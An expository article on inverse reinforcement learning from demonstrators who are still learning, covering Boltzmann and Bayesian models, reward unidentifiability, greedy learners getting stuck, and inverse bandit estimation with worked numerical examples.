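# Inverse reinforcement learning from people who are still learning

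## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it watches?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Researchers use it when the reward is hard to write down. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a cooperative driver who might still struggle to describe her own incentives and a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse.

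Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the person they observe already knows what they like and occasionally chooses by mistake, so they make no allowance for someone who is still finding out. Suppose a person joins a film service and tries some comedies, two documentaries and a horror film in the first month, then watches almost nothing but thrillers. The service records what they chose but not whether they enjoyed it, and most methods would treat the first month's choices as if the person already knew their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) introduces this difficulty with a similar recommender, which has to infer a viewer's tastes while the viewer is still discovering them and many of their choices are poor guides to those tastes.

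The demonstrator is the person, animal or program being observed, and the observer is the system that tries to infer the reward. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which is a fair summary of what they assume about it.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

Most of the literature describes the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of moving to each state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. For the viewer, the state might record which episodes they have seen, and each action is choosing a title on the screen. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

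The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the demonstrator can expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E is the average over both. Suppose the first half of a series is worth 0 to the viewer, the second half is worth 2 but only becomes available the next evening, and γ is 0.9. Starting the series has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is higher than the Q-value of 1 for a film worth 1 tonight with nothing to follow. A choice with no immediate reward can therefore be the right one, so an observer has to reason about Q-values to infer R. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value that any policy could achieve.

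The observer sees a list of states and actions and usually knows how the surroundings work, but it does not see the reward function R. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave machine learning its first algorithms for the problem. It defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the person already acts optimally.

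### The Boltzmann model of error

Nobody behaves optimally all the time, and a single slip would contradict a model in which the demonstrator never errs. The usual repair is to let the demonstrator choose at random, with better actions more probable:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every available action b. Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks every action with equal probability, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action.

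For example, a viewer who cares only about tonight's film might value a thriller at 2, a comedy at 1 and a documentary at 0. With β = 1, the viewer picks them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. With β = 3, the probabilities are about 95 per cent, 5 per cent and a fraction of one per cent. Errors are informative in this model because the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference in value. An observer who knows β could therefore estimate the differences in value between genres from a long enough record of choices, but without β the scale of those values can't be determined, because β = 2 with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 gives the same probabilities as β = 1 with values of 2, 1 and 0.

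The standard version keeps β and the Q-values fixed across all observations, so the viewer makes as many mistakes on the hundredth evening as on the first and learns from none of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise note that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise the true reward and is not itself a model of learning or exploration. It could imitate exploration if β rose without limit over time.

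### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a choice rule of this kind inside Bayes' theorem. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before it has seen anything. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if that candidate were true:

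P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor after the prior grows exponentially with the Q-value that the chosen action would have under an optimal policy for R. Transition probabilities also affect which states are recorded, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem. The prior can include knowledge about the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a distribution concentrated near zero when most states probably have negligible reward, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when a few states are goals and the rest are not.

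In a simple example, either thrillers are worth 1 to the viewer and comedies 0, or the reverse, and the observer starts with even odds. With β = 1, the viewer picks a thriller on a given evening with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so each thriller multiplies the odds in favour of thrillers by about 2.7, and each comedy divides them by the same amount. After six comedies and four thrillers, the odds favour comedies by about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The order makes no difference, so the observer reaches the same answer even if all six comedies came before the four thrillers, as they might for a viewer who had just discovered thrillers.

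Ramachandran and Amir base the likelihood of a demonstration on two assumptions about the demonstrator. The first is that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, and they specifically exclude one who takes random actions in order to explore. The exponent in their formula therefore uses the value a choice has for someone who will act perfectly from then on and so has nothing left to learn, and the probability of the choice rises with that value. The second is that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what happened at earlier steps. This lets them multiply the probabilities of individual choices without including the history, on which each choice would depend if earlier outcomes could affect the policy.

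Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator, which may well have learned its policy by reinforcement learning, has finished learning before the observer arrives. The policy need not be optimal. In one experiment they stopped the demonstrator's learning short of the optimal policy, though reasonably close to it, and their method still estimated the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's. Tolerating a fixed level of error improves on the original formulation, but it does not account for a demonstrator whose errors shrink during the observations. Later work has mostly kept this restriction. For example, *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes a stationary policy that optimises a fixed, unknown reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found the same assumption in the vast majority of the literature,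 including papers that relax optimality in other ways.

### Why perfect behaviour does not settle the reward

Even when a demonstrator never errs, more than one reward function can explain their behavior, so the demonstrator's mistakes are not the only reason an observer may fail to recover the reward.

A theorem of Ng and Russell, which Amin and Singh restate, shows why. A policy is optimal for a reward function if and only if, in every state, no other action has a higher Q-value under that policy than the action the policy picks. With the policy fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the theorem turns the observed policy into a list of linear inequalities, and every reward function that satisfies them is a possible explanation. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them because it makes both sides equal. For example, a viewer who enjoys every film equally has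 no reason to prefer one policy to another and might watch only thrillers by chance.

More data of the same kind cannot exclude the constant reward. Amin and Singh add that any algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent demonstrators would have to misjudge some of the others, since an indifferent demonstrator can behave exactly like one who cares. They also show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, never changes which policies are optimal. They regard this as harmless because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in different units. They are more concerned that two rewards with different incentives can have the same optimal behaviour in one environment and different optimal behaviour in another. An experimenter who can choose the environments freely can remove that ambiguity with a few experiments,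 but an observer of ordinary life can rarely choose them.

Reward shaping is less obvious than a change of units. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an extra reward for each move between states, in the form

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state. Let Φ be 10 while a series is half watched and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The viewer receives an extra 9 on starting a series and loses 10 on finishing it. If they finish the next evening, the discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The same cancellation happens along any path, however long, and leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the demonstrator cannot influence. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not move. Ng and colleagues proved a converse as well: apart from positive linear rescaling, this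 is the only form of added reward that is safe in every environment.

This ambiguity remains under the Boltzmann model. Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), which cancels in the formula, so even the pattern of errors stays the same. Cao and colleagues, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved a strong form of this for a demonstrator whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, which leads to Boltzmann-type choice probabilities. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values. The observer can therefore choose any values and still explain everything it saw. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from such a demonstrator narrows down the reward, and doing so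 requires restrictions on its form or a convention that fixes the potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

### Demonstrators who learn

The simplest setting for a learning demonstrator is the bandit, a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown at first. There is only one state, so the demonstrator only has to decide which arm to try next. Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, calculate expected regret by multiplying each arm's shortfall against the best arm by the expected number of times it is chosen, then adding up the results. If thrillers give 0.8 on average, comedies 0.5 and documentaries 0.3, a viewer who spends 10 evenings on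 comedies and 6 on documentaries has a regret of 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per step falls to zero over time, so it can still make many poor choices early on.

Four learning rules recur in this literature.

- Epsilon-greedy: choose the arm with the best average so far, except that with a small probability ε choose at random.
- Upper confidence bound: add to each arm's average a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more trials, and choose the highest total. In one version that Guo and colleagues study, the margin is √(2 log T / n) for an arm with n trials in a run of T rounds. With T = 100 it is about 3.0 after one trial and 0.6 after 25.
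- Thompson sampling: keep a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draw one value from each distribution, and choose the arm with the highest draw.
- Q-learning: in problems with several states, keep a table of estimated Q-values, and after each step move the entry for the latest action towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

Q-learning updates estimates but needs a rule for turning them into choices. Giles and Chan use the Boltzmann formula and start every estimate at zero, so their simulated demonstrators act entirely at random at first. A demonstrator who uses upper confidence bounds is in some ways harder for the standard observer to interpret. For example, a viewer who chooses this way may pick a documentary because they have seen so few, and an observer with a Boltzmann model would count the choice as evidence that they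 like documentaries.

Demonstrators also differ in what they are learning, and Giles and Chan give three examples. A user of a recommender may not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it, so they are learning their own tastes. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot gets faster as they learn how the equipment responds, which is knowledge of the environment. A person labelling images may misread the instructions at first and improve with practice, so they are learning how to carry out the task. The differences matter because the same change in behaviour can have different causes. A viewer who gives up on horror may have found out that they dislike it, or only that the "horror" label on this service leads to bad films. In the second case, the observer should not lower its estimate of how much they like horror.

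In all of these cases, the reward itself does not change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this explicit for one of their models, in which the learner acts on an estimate of a fixed true reward and the estimate approaches the truth over time. But a person's preferences can also change, and behaviour alone may not show whether they have. If the viewer liked thrillers best all along, their later choices are evidence of what they preferred on the first evening, and the early comedies were mistakes or experiments. If they came to like thrillers in the second month, the comedies were the right choice when they watched them. Cao and colleagues' result implies that some reward function explains each policy the viewer passes through, so a different reward for every evening would fit the whole record without any learning. The observer therefore has to assume that the reward is fixed, or support that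 claim with evidence from outside the choices.

In the 1998 paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI research, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether the reward could be determined "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo and colleagues recall. Two years later, he and Ng assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and most later work did the same. Guo and colleagues return to Russell's question because they think an observer may learn more from the learning period than from the finished policy, since the moment at which a demonstrator gives up on an option can show how much worse it is.

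## What goes wrong when a learner is treated as an expert?

An observer that mistakes a learner for an expert can become almost certain of the opposite of the truth, and more observation can make the error larger. An example with two dishes shows how this happens.

A diner eats at the same canteen every day and chooses between dish A and dish B. The diner knows from experience that A is worth 0.5. B is new, and each serving is worth 1 if it pleases the diner and 0 if it disappoints. It pleases with probability 0.7, so B is better than A by 0.2 on average, but the diner does not know this. The diner tries B and keeps ordering it, but goes back to A for good if B's average falls below 0.5. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem of this form, which it calls a 1½-arm bandit because only one of the two options has an unknown value. Like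 the diner, the learner in the paper is greedy, meaning that it always takes the option that looks best and never tries one just to find out more.

How often does the diner give up the better dish? Keep a running count that goes up by one when B pleases and down by one when it disappoints. The average stays at 0.5 or above as long as the count is not negative, so the diner leaves B when the count first reaches −1. Let x be the probability that the count ever falls to one below its starting point. Either the first serving disappoints, with probability 0.3, or it pleases and the count then has to fall by two, which has probability x². Therefore

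x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) derives the general formula. A random walk that steps up with probability p, where p is above one half, and down with probability q has a (q/p)ᵇ chance of ever falling b steps below its start. Here b = 1 and q/p = 0.3/0.7, so the diner has a 3/7 chance, or about 43 per cent, of abandoning the better dish. Of the diners who ever give up B, 70 per cent do so after a single serving.

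### The same meals under two models

Suppose B disappoints the diner the first time. Over 100 meals, the observer sees the diner order B once and A 99 times, but cannot see whether the diner enjoyed any of the meals.

A Boltzmann observer with β = 5 best fits 99 orders of A and one of B by estimating that A is better by ln(99)/5, or about 0.92, when A is actually worse by 0.2. A difference that large is impossible, because A is worth 0.5 and B cannot be worth less than zero. An observer given these limits would estimate B's value as zero. Without them, the estimate grows as the diner keeps eating A, reaching 1.38 after 1,000 meals. A different positive β would not correct the error, because it would change the size of the estimate but not its sign.

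Suppose an observer knows the diner's rule but not the probability θ that B pleases, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The diner orders B first whatever θ is, so the first order carries no evidence. The diner moves to A at the second meal only if the first serving disappointed, which has probability 1 − θ. After that the diner eats A whatever θ is, so the remaining 98 meals carry no evidence either. The posterior is therefore Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1 − θ) and mean 1/3. It leaves a 25 per cent chance that B is the better dish, whether the observer has seen two meals, 100 or 10,000. If the diner had instead left B after the third serving, the observer could conclude that one serving had pleased and two had disappointed, and the chance would be 31 per cent.

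Modelling the learning still gives the wrong answer here. The observer's mean estimate for B is 1/3, while the true value is 0.7, because the diner's only experience of B was bad and the record contains no other evidence about it. But modelling the learning does prevent false confidence. Given the same uniform prior, the Boltzmann observer would put the chance that B is better at less than one in 10²⁶.

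### Why the mistakes do not average out

A diner who knows that B is worth 0.7 and makes Boltzmann errors with β = 5 orders B with probability 0.73 at every meal, and the errors are independent from one meal to the next. The observer's estimate of the difference in value is typically off by about 0.045 after 100 meals and by about 0.0045 after 10,000. The standard observer can tolerate independent errors because their effect on the estimate shrinks as meals accumulate.

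After a single disappointing serving of B, the greedy diner wrongly settles on A and eats it 99 times. The Boltzmann observer multiplies the probabilities of those 99 meals together as if the diner had compared the dishes afresh before each one. Chan and colleagues describe learners' errors as "stateful and self-reinforcing", meaning that they depend on what has happened to the learner so far, and that each error keeps the learner from the experience that might have corrected it.

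Watching more diners does not solve this problem, even though bad luck does not strike all of them. If B pleases with probability 0.7, four diners in seven stay with it, so B makes up 57 per cent of all meals in the long run. A Boltzmann observer that pools the records then estimates that B is better by ln(4/3)/5, or about 0.06. This estimate has the right sign but is less than a third of the true margin. If B pleases with probability 0.55, a diner abandons it with probability 0.45/0.55, so 82 per cent of diners end up with the worse dish. The observer then estimates that A is better by 0.30, when it is actually worse by 0.05. Most diners finish on the worse dish whenever B pleases with a probability between one half and two thirds.

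Luck in the other direction does not balance this out, because a diner who overrates B keeps ordering it and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates B stops ordering it and has no chance to correct it. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias remains even when learners choose an underrated option less often instead of avoiding it altogether.

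Even a diner who ate B ten times before judging it, and then followed the same rule, would abandon it with a probability of about 11 per cent. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy learners can get stuck. Their condition depends on what they call a decoy, an alternative set of rewards in which a worse option keeps its true average reward but is the best one. In the canteen, a world where B pleases only 30 per cent of the time is a decoy. A is still worth 0.5 in that world but is the better dish, so the diner can't learn which world is real by eating A, however often. If the possible rewards include a decoy, a greedy learner who starts with one sample of each option has some chance of choosing the worse option for ever, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Without a decoy, the learner's regret per step falls to zero. A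 diner who knew that the two dishes were worth 1.2 in total would be safe, because they could work out the value of B from the value of A.

The probability of getting stuck can be very small, as Slivkins and colleagues point out, but it is often above zero. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that learning also fails under many other short-sighted rules, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of failure as typical when options have separate, unknown rewards.

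People do not always behave like the greedy diner. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that stays stable through long experience a "learning trap", and trace it to the way beliefs and choices affect each other. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested when such beliefs last. Their participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. Before this, the researchers had arranged 16 preset draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, to make one bag look better. In the first experiment, a good draw won points, and the 300 participants showed no lasting bias. In the second, a good draw only avoided a loss, and both the participants' choices and their estimates of the odds showed signs of a lasting bias. An observer therefore cannot assume that everyone who has settled on an option is stuck, or that nobody is.

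### A Bayesian procedure for learning demonstrators

In the canteen, the observer could work out by hand how a learner would behave for each θ. Giles and Chan give a general procedure for doing this by simulation. They describe a learner by two rules. One turns the learner's current estimates into a policy, and the other updates those estimates after each trajectory (one complete run of states and actions). The observer has to know both rules and the learner's initial estimates. The observer then proceeds as follows.

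1. Assign each candidate reward function its prior probability and a simulated learner of its own. All the simulated learners start with the same estimates.
2. For each candidate, compute the policy that its simulated learner would follow at this point.
3. Multiply the candidate's probability by the probability that this policy gives to the actions in the next observed trajectory.
4. Fill in the rewards that the demonstrator would have received along that trajectory if the candidate were true.
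5. Update the simulated learner's estimates with those rewards, then return to step 2 for the next trajectory.

Dividing by the total at the end makes the probabilities sum to one. The fourth step makes the procedure possible. The observer sees the demonstrator's actions but never the rewards, and each candidate implies what rewards those actions would have produced.

A second diner starts with an estimate of zero for both dishes, updates each estimate to the average reward from that dish, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. The observer gives even odds to two candidates: either A is always worth 1 and B nothing, or the reverse. The diner orders B and then A. The first order has probability 0.5 under both candidates, so it doesn't change the odds. If B were the good dish, the diner would have received 1 from it and would order A next with probability 0.12. If A were the good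 dish, the diner would have received nothing from B, both estimates would still be zero, and the probability of ordering A next would be 0.5. The second order therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 4.2 and raises the probability that A is the good dish to 81 per cent. For the standard observer, the two orders cancel and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

For the original diner, a candidate value of θ determines how often B pleases the diner, but not whether a particular serving did. The observer therefore has to average over the possible outcomes, which is where the factor 1 − θ came from.

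### What the wrong model costs in simulations

Giles and Chan tested the effect of a wrong model on a five-by-five grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 per cent. The ground was slippery, so with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 the demonstrator moved at right angles to its chosen direction. Some demonstrators were stationary and Boltzmann-rational, and others were Q-learners. Both kinds had β = 2, which the observer knew.

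They then gave the observer the wrong model, pairing a stationary model with the Q-learners and a Q-learning model with the stationary demonstrators. They ran each mismatch 150 times and showed the observer 181 trajectories. In both cases, the average probability that the observer assigned to the true reward ended barely above its starting value of 4 per cent.

The earliest trajectories hurt the inference most. An observer that assumes competence interprets a Q-learner's random first moves as evidence about its reward. An observer that assumes a beginner makes the opposite mistake and attributes a competent demonstrator's well-aimed first moves to chance. Later trajectories were individually more informative, partly because a learner that converges comes to behave as the stationary model predicts. But the final probability is a product over all the trajectories, so the early ones still affect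 it.

Treating a learner as an expert did harm, but so did treating an expert as a learner, so an observer cannot avoid the problem by assuming that everyone is learning. It needs some reason to think that a particular demonstrator is learning, such as an unfamiliar task. Within the same grid, a mistake about how the demonstrator learned usually did less harm than a mistake about whether it learned at all. But the evidence comes from simulated demonstrators in a small environment, and we cannot tell from an average near 4 per cent whether the observer stayed undecided in most runs or was confidently wrong in most and right in a few.

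Chan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four-armed bandits whose arms paid 1 or 0, with unknown probabilities drawn from a uniform prior. The observer saw five choices by a simulated learner, but not the rewards. It estimated the four probabilities twice, once using the correct model of the learner and once assuming a near-optimal demonstrator, who already knows the best arm and chooses at random only 10 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues reported the logarithm of the probability density that each estimate placed on the true values.

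| How the demonstrator really chose | Correct model | Near-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Three of these rules, or similar versions of them, appeared in the previous section. Researchers model human choice with the upper credible limit, a noisy rule related to upper confidence bounds. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a choice that was just rewarded and otherwise switches at random. The Gittins index is the optimal rule for a learner who discounts future rewards and never has to stop.

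An observer that has seen no choices scores 0. Each arm's probability lies between 0 and 1, so a uniform prior has density 1 everywhere, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A score of −0.23 means that the density at the true values has fallen to 0.79, so the observer would have done better to ignore the five choices it saw. With the correct model of the same epsilon-greedy learner, the density is 1.63, about twice as high.

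A single negative score could be bad luck. In the canteen, even the observer with the correct model ends with a density of 0.6 at the true value of 0.7, which is lower than its prior density there. But over many demonstrators whose rewards come from the prior, a correct model's average score cannot fall below zero, because the evidence helps more than it misleads. This guarantee does not hold for a wrong model, and three of the five near-optimal scores are negative.

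The comparison also shows that the harm varies with the learner's strategy. The near-optimal model still learned something from win-stay-lose-shift and the Gittins index, though far less than the correct model did. Even the correct model learned almost nothing from Thompson sampling, whose choices contain a lot of randomness. Five choices are also a short record, made when a learner knows least. Chan and colleagues also proved that a robot that helps a greedy learner using the wrong model can keep failing forever.

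### Letting the demonstrator practise first

If the trouble comes from early mistakes, researchers can let people practise and begin recording once their behaviour has settled. Giles and Chan regard their results as a justification for this common precaution, and they cite the instructions in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In that study, contractors compared short clips of a program playing Atari video games and picked the better one. They first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. The contractors were judging play rather than demonstrating it, but they also had something to learn before their choices were informative. The study asked for no practice from those who judged simulated robots, and their instructions spelled out what counted as good movement.

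Practice works if it leads to good behaviour. Five minutes with an Atari game will probably teach someone that being shot is bad, because the game keeps supplying the evidence whatever the player does. The canteen supplies evidence about a dish only when the diner orders it. If diners practise for 50 meals and we record the next 50, nearly three in seven will have given up B before the recording starts, and their records will contain only A. The Boltzmann observer then has even less evidence than before, because the data no longer include the one order of B, and its estimate of A's advantage has no upper limit. These diners' behaviour is stable but still wrong. Giles and Chan likewise expect their simulated Q-learners to converge in simple environments, but note that the learners may fail to if they explore too little.

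A practice period also discards the record of the demonstrator learning, which an observer that models the learning could use. Such an observer estimates a 25 per cent chance that B is better if a diner leaves B after one serving, and a 34 per cent chance if the diner leaves after five. Without the practice meals, it cannot tell these diners apart.

In many settings, there is no separate learning period whose data can be discarded. A film service has to make recommendations during a viewer's first month, while the viewer is still learning, and it keeps adding new titles for the viewer to learn about.

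## What can a learner's choices reveal that an expert's cannot?

If an expert never chooses an option, an observer can infer only that something else is better. Learners have to try the option before rejecting it, and how many tries they need depends on how much worse it is. The learning period, which misleads a standard observer, can therefore show how much worse the option is when an expert's choices would not.

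Suppose a news site has two headlines, A and B, for the same article, and a program chooses which one to show each of 10,000 visitors. The reward is 1 if the visitor reads to the end and 0 otherwise. A rival site can see which headline appears each time, but not who finishes the article. A program that started with the information that A was better would show A every time, so the rival could not tell whether B was slightly worse or much worse. A program that had to learn which headline was better would stop showing B quickly if B were much worse, but only after a long comparison if B were slightly worse.

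Guo and colleagues call the rival's task the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees every choice in a single run but none of the rewards. The observer also knows the learning algorithm and the best arm's average reward, but not which arm is best. The task is to estimate the average reward of every other arm. The observer needs the best arm's average reward because adding 0.1 to every arm's reward would not change the choices of any natural learner. Without that figure, the observer can still estimate each arm's gap, meaning how far its average reward falls below the best arm's. Ranking the arms is much easier than estimating the gaps, because the observer can count how often the learner chose each one.

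### A limit on every observer

However clever the observer's method, its accuracy depends on how often the learner tried the arm in question. Let n be the expected number of trials of one of the worse arms. Guo and colleagues prove that

expected error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

The theorem covers rewards of 0 or 1 with averages between 1/4 and 3/4. It states that for every such bandit there is a nearly identical one, and that any method must have at least this much error on one of the two.

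The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the average reward of one arm, by about 0.3/√n. If the program shows headline B 800 times, that difference is about 0.011. Chance typically moves the average of 800 such rewards by about 0.018, so even the program, which has the rewards, could not reliably tell the worlds apart. The rival cannot do better, because it sees only the choices that the program based on those rewards. Guo and colleagues note that the same bound applies to an observer who also sees the rewards. Trials of headline A do not help, because the rewards from one arm carry no information about another.

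For 800 trials the bound is only about 0.002, far below the error an observer would have in practice. The rate at which the bound shrinks matters more than its value. Halving it takes four times as many tries of the arm, which an efficient learner avoids. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that a standard no-regret learner tries a worse arm a number of times proportional to log T in T rounds, so the bound shrinks only as 1/√(log T). Halving it then means multiplying log T by four, which would lengthen a run of 10,000 rounds to 10¹⁶.

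### Estimating the gap from the last trial

An observer can come close to this limit if the learner uses successive arm elimination, an algorithm that works in epochs:

1. In each epoch, try every remaining arm once.
2. After t epochs, calculate a confidence width C = √(2 log T / t). With high probability, each arm's true average lies within C of its average so far.
3. Drop any arm whose average is at least 2C below the highest average.
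4. When only one arm remains, choose it until the end of the run.

The third step gives the observer its estimate. If the program still shows B after one epoch and drops it after the next, the difference between the two averages was less than 2C at the first check and at least 2C at the second. C barely changes between neighbouring epochs, so the difference must be close to 2C. After many trials the averages are also close to the true values, and therefore

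gap ≈ 2C = 2√(2 log T / t)

where t is now the epoch of the last trial. In the example, T is 10,000 and log T is 9.21. If the program drops B at epoch 800, C is √(18.42/800), or about 0.15, and the gap is about 0.30. A rival who knew that 70 per cent of visitors finish the article under the better headline would conclude that about 40 per cent finish it under B. The chance error in a difference between two averages of 800 trials is at most about 0.025, so the rival has measured the gap to within roughly 8 per cent without seeing a single reward.

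A gap of 0.60 would typically lead the program to drop B near epoch 205, and a gap of 0.20 near epoch 1,840. If the program is still alternating between the headlines after all 10,000 visitors, the gap is probably below about 0.12. Longer runs improve the estimate very slowly. A million visitors would let the program collect more evidence before dropping B, but would reduce the chance error only from about 8 per cent of the gap to about 7 per cent.

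Learners that use upper confidence bounds need a different calculation because they never permanently drop an arm. They choose the arm with the highest total of average reward and margin, where the margin after n trials is again √(2 log T / n). The observer takes the most frequently chosen arm, here A, to be the best, and finds the last round in which the learner chose B before returning to A. B's total was at least as high as A's when the learner chose B, but A's was at least as high as B's when it returned to A, after only one more trial of B. The two totals must therefore have been almost equal, so the gap in average reward is about B's margin minus A's.

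Suppose the upper-confidence learner has now shown B 150 times and A 9,000 times. B's margin is 0.35 and A's is 0.05, so the estimated gap is about 0.30. Successive elimination needed 800 trials of B, more than five times as many, to give the same estimate, because it tries both arms equally until it can tell them apart. The upper-confidence learner wastes fewer visitors on B, but the chance error in its average for B is about 0.04, compared with 0.018 after 800 trials.

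Guo and colleagues prove that for both kinds of learner the expected error is at most a constant times √(log(n√K)/n), where K is the number of arms, provided the run is long enough for the best arm to dominate it. This matches the lower bound except for the constant and the logarithm. Averaging all n rewards would give an error of order 1/√n, so not seeing the rewards adds surprisingly little error when the observer knows the algorithm exactly.

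### Accuracy and regret

The observer benefits from exploration that adds to the learner's regret. To study this, Guo and colleagues widen the margins of both algorithms by replacing log T with (T^α − 1)/α, where α lies between 0 and 1. This expression approaches log T as α approaches 0. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, it equals 36, almost four times log T. A program using successive elimination with these wider margins would need about 3,200 epochs, rather than about 820, to drop a headline with a gap of 0.30. Its regret would rise from about 250 lost readers to about 960, and the chance error in the rival's estimate would fall by half. For two arms, the theory gives an error of order √(gap/regret).

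Guo and colleagues checked this relationship with simulated learners choosing between two arms worth 1 and 0.5 on average. They used 100 demonstrations per setting, with 500 to 5,000 rounds. Wider margins led to more regret and smaller estimation errors. On a logarithmic plot of squared error against regret, learners with different margins fell on the same line. Its slope was very close to −1, so doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. In a second simulation with four arms worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worse arms were harder to estimate because the learner tried them less often.

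### Choices that do not determine the gaps

A learner can have low regret without revealing anything about the size of a gap. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of explore-then-commit, a no-regret algorithm in which the learner chooses at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3) and then commits to the arm with the best average. For 10,000 visitors, that could mean about 460 random choices followed by 9,540 of the winning headline. The record would look the same whether B was worse by 0.1 or by 0.6. An observer can estimate the gaps only if changing them would change the sequence of choices.

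Could the observer avoid relying on the exact algorithm by using only the number of trials? Efficient learners try an arm about (log T)/gap² times, up to a constant, which suggests the estimate

gap ≈ C₀ √(log T / n)

with the same constant C₀ for every arm. The difficulty is choosing C₀. The value 2√2 gives exactly the estimate for successive elimination, so an arm with 800 trials has an estimated gap of 0.30. The upper-confidence learner in the example tried B 150 times for the same gap, and this formula would put it at 0.70. Watching for longer would not correct the mistake, because the learner's number of trials keeps growing in proportion to log T and the ratio inside the square root stays the same. Guo and colleagues show that the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that its error does not shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

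An observer who knows which of the two algorithms the learner uses, but not the constant in the confidence width, can still recover all the gaps up to a common scale. Suppose a program using successive elimination drops one headline at epoch 200 and another at epoch 800. The widths at those epochs are in the ratio 1/√200 to 1/√800, or 2 to 1, so the first headline is about twice as far below the best as the second. The rival can conclude this without knowing the constant. Similarly, an observer of a Boltzmann-rational expert cannot determine the scale without knowing β. For observers who do not know the algorithm at all, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees in some settings and impossibility in others.

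### Batteries, genes and films

Guo and colleagues also tried their estimators on data from laboratory experiments. In one test, each arm was a protocol for charging a battery quickly, and the reward was how long the battery lasted. In principle, a researcher could infer the battery lifetimes for all the protocols from a laboratory's log of which ones it tested, and in what order, without repeating the experiments. Guo and colleagues took 20 of the 224 protocols in a published dataset and fitted a normal distribution to each protocol's battery lifetimes, which came partly from real batteries and partly from physical simulation. An upper-confidence learner then searched for the protocol that gave the longest battery life.

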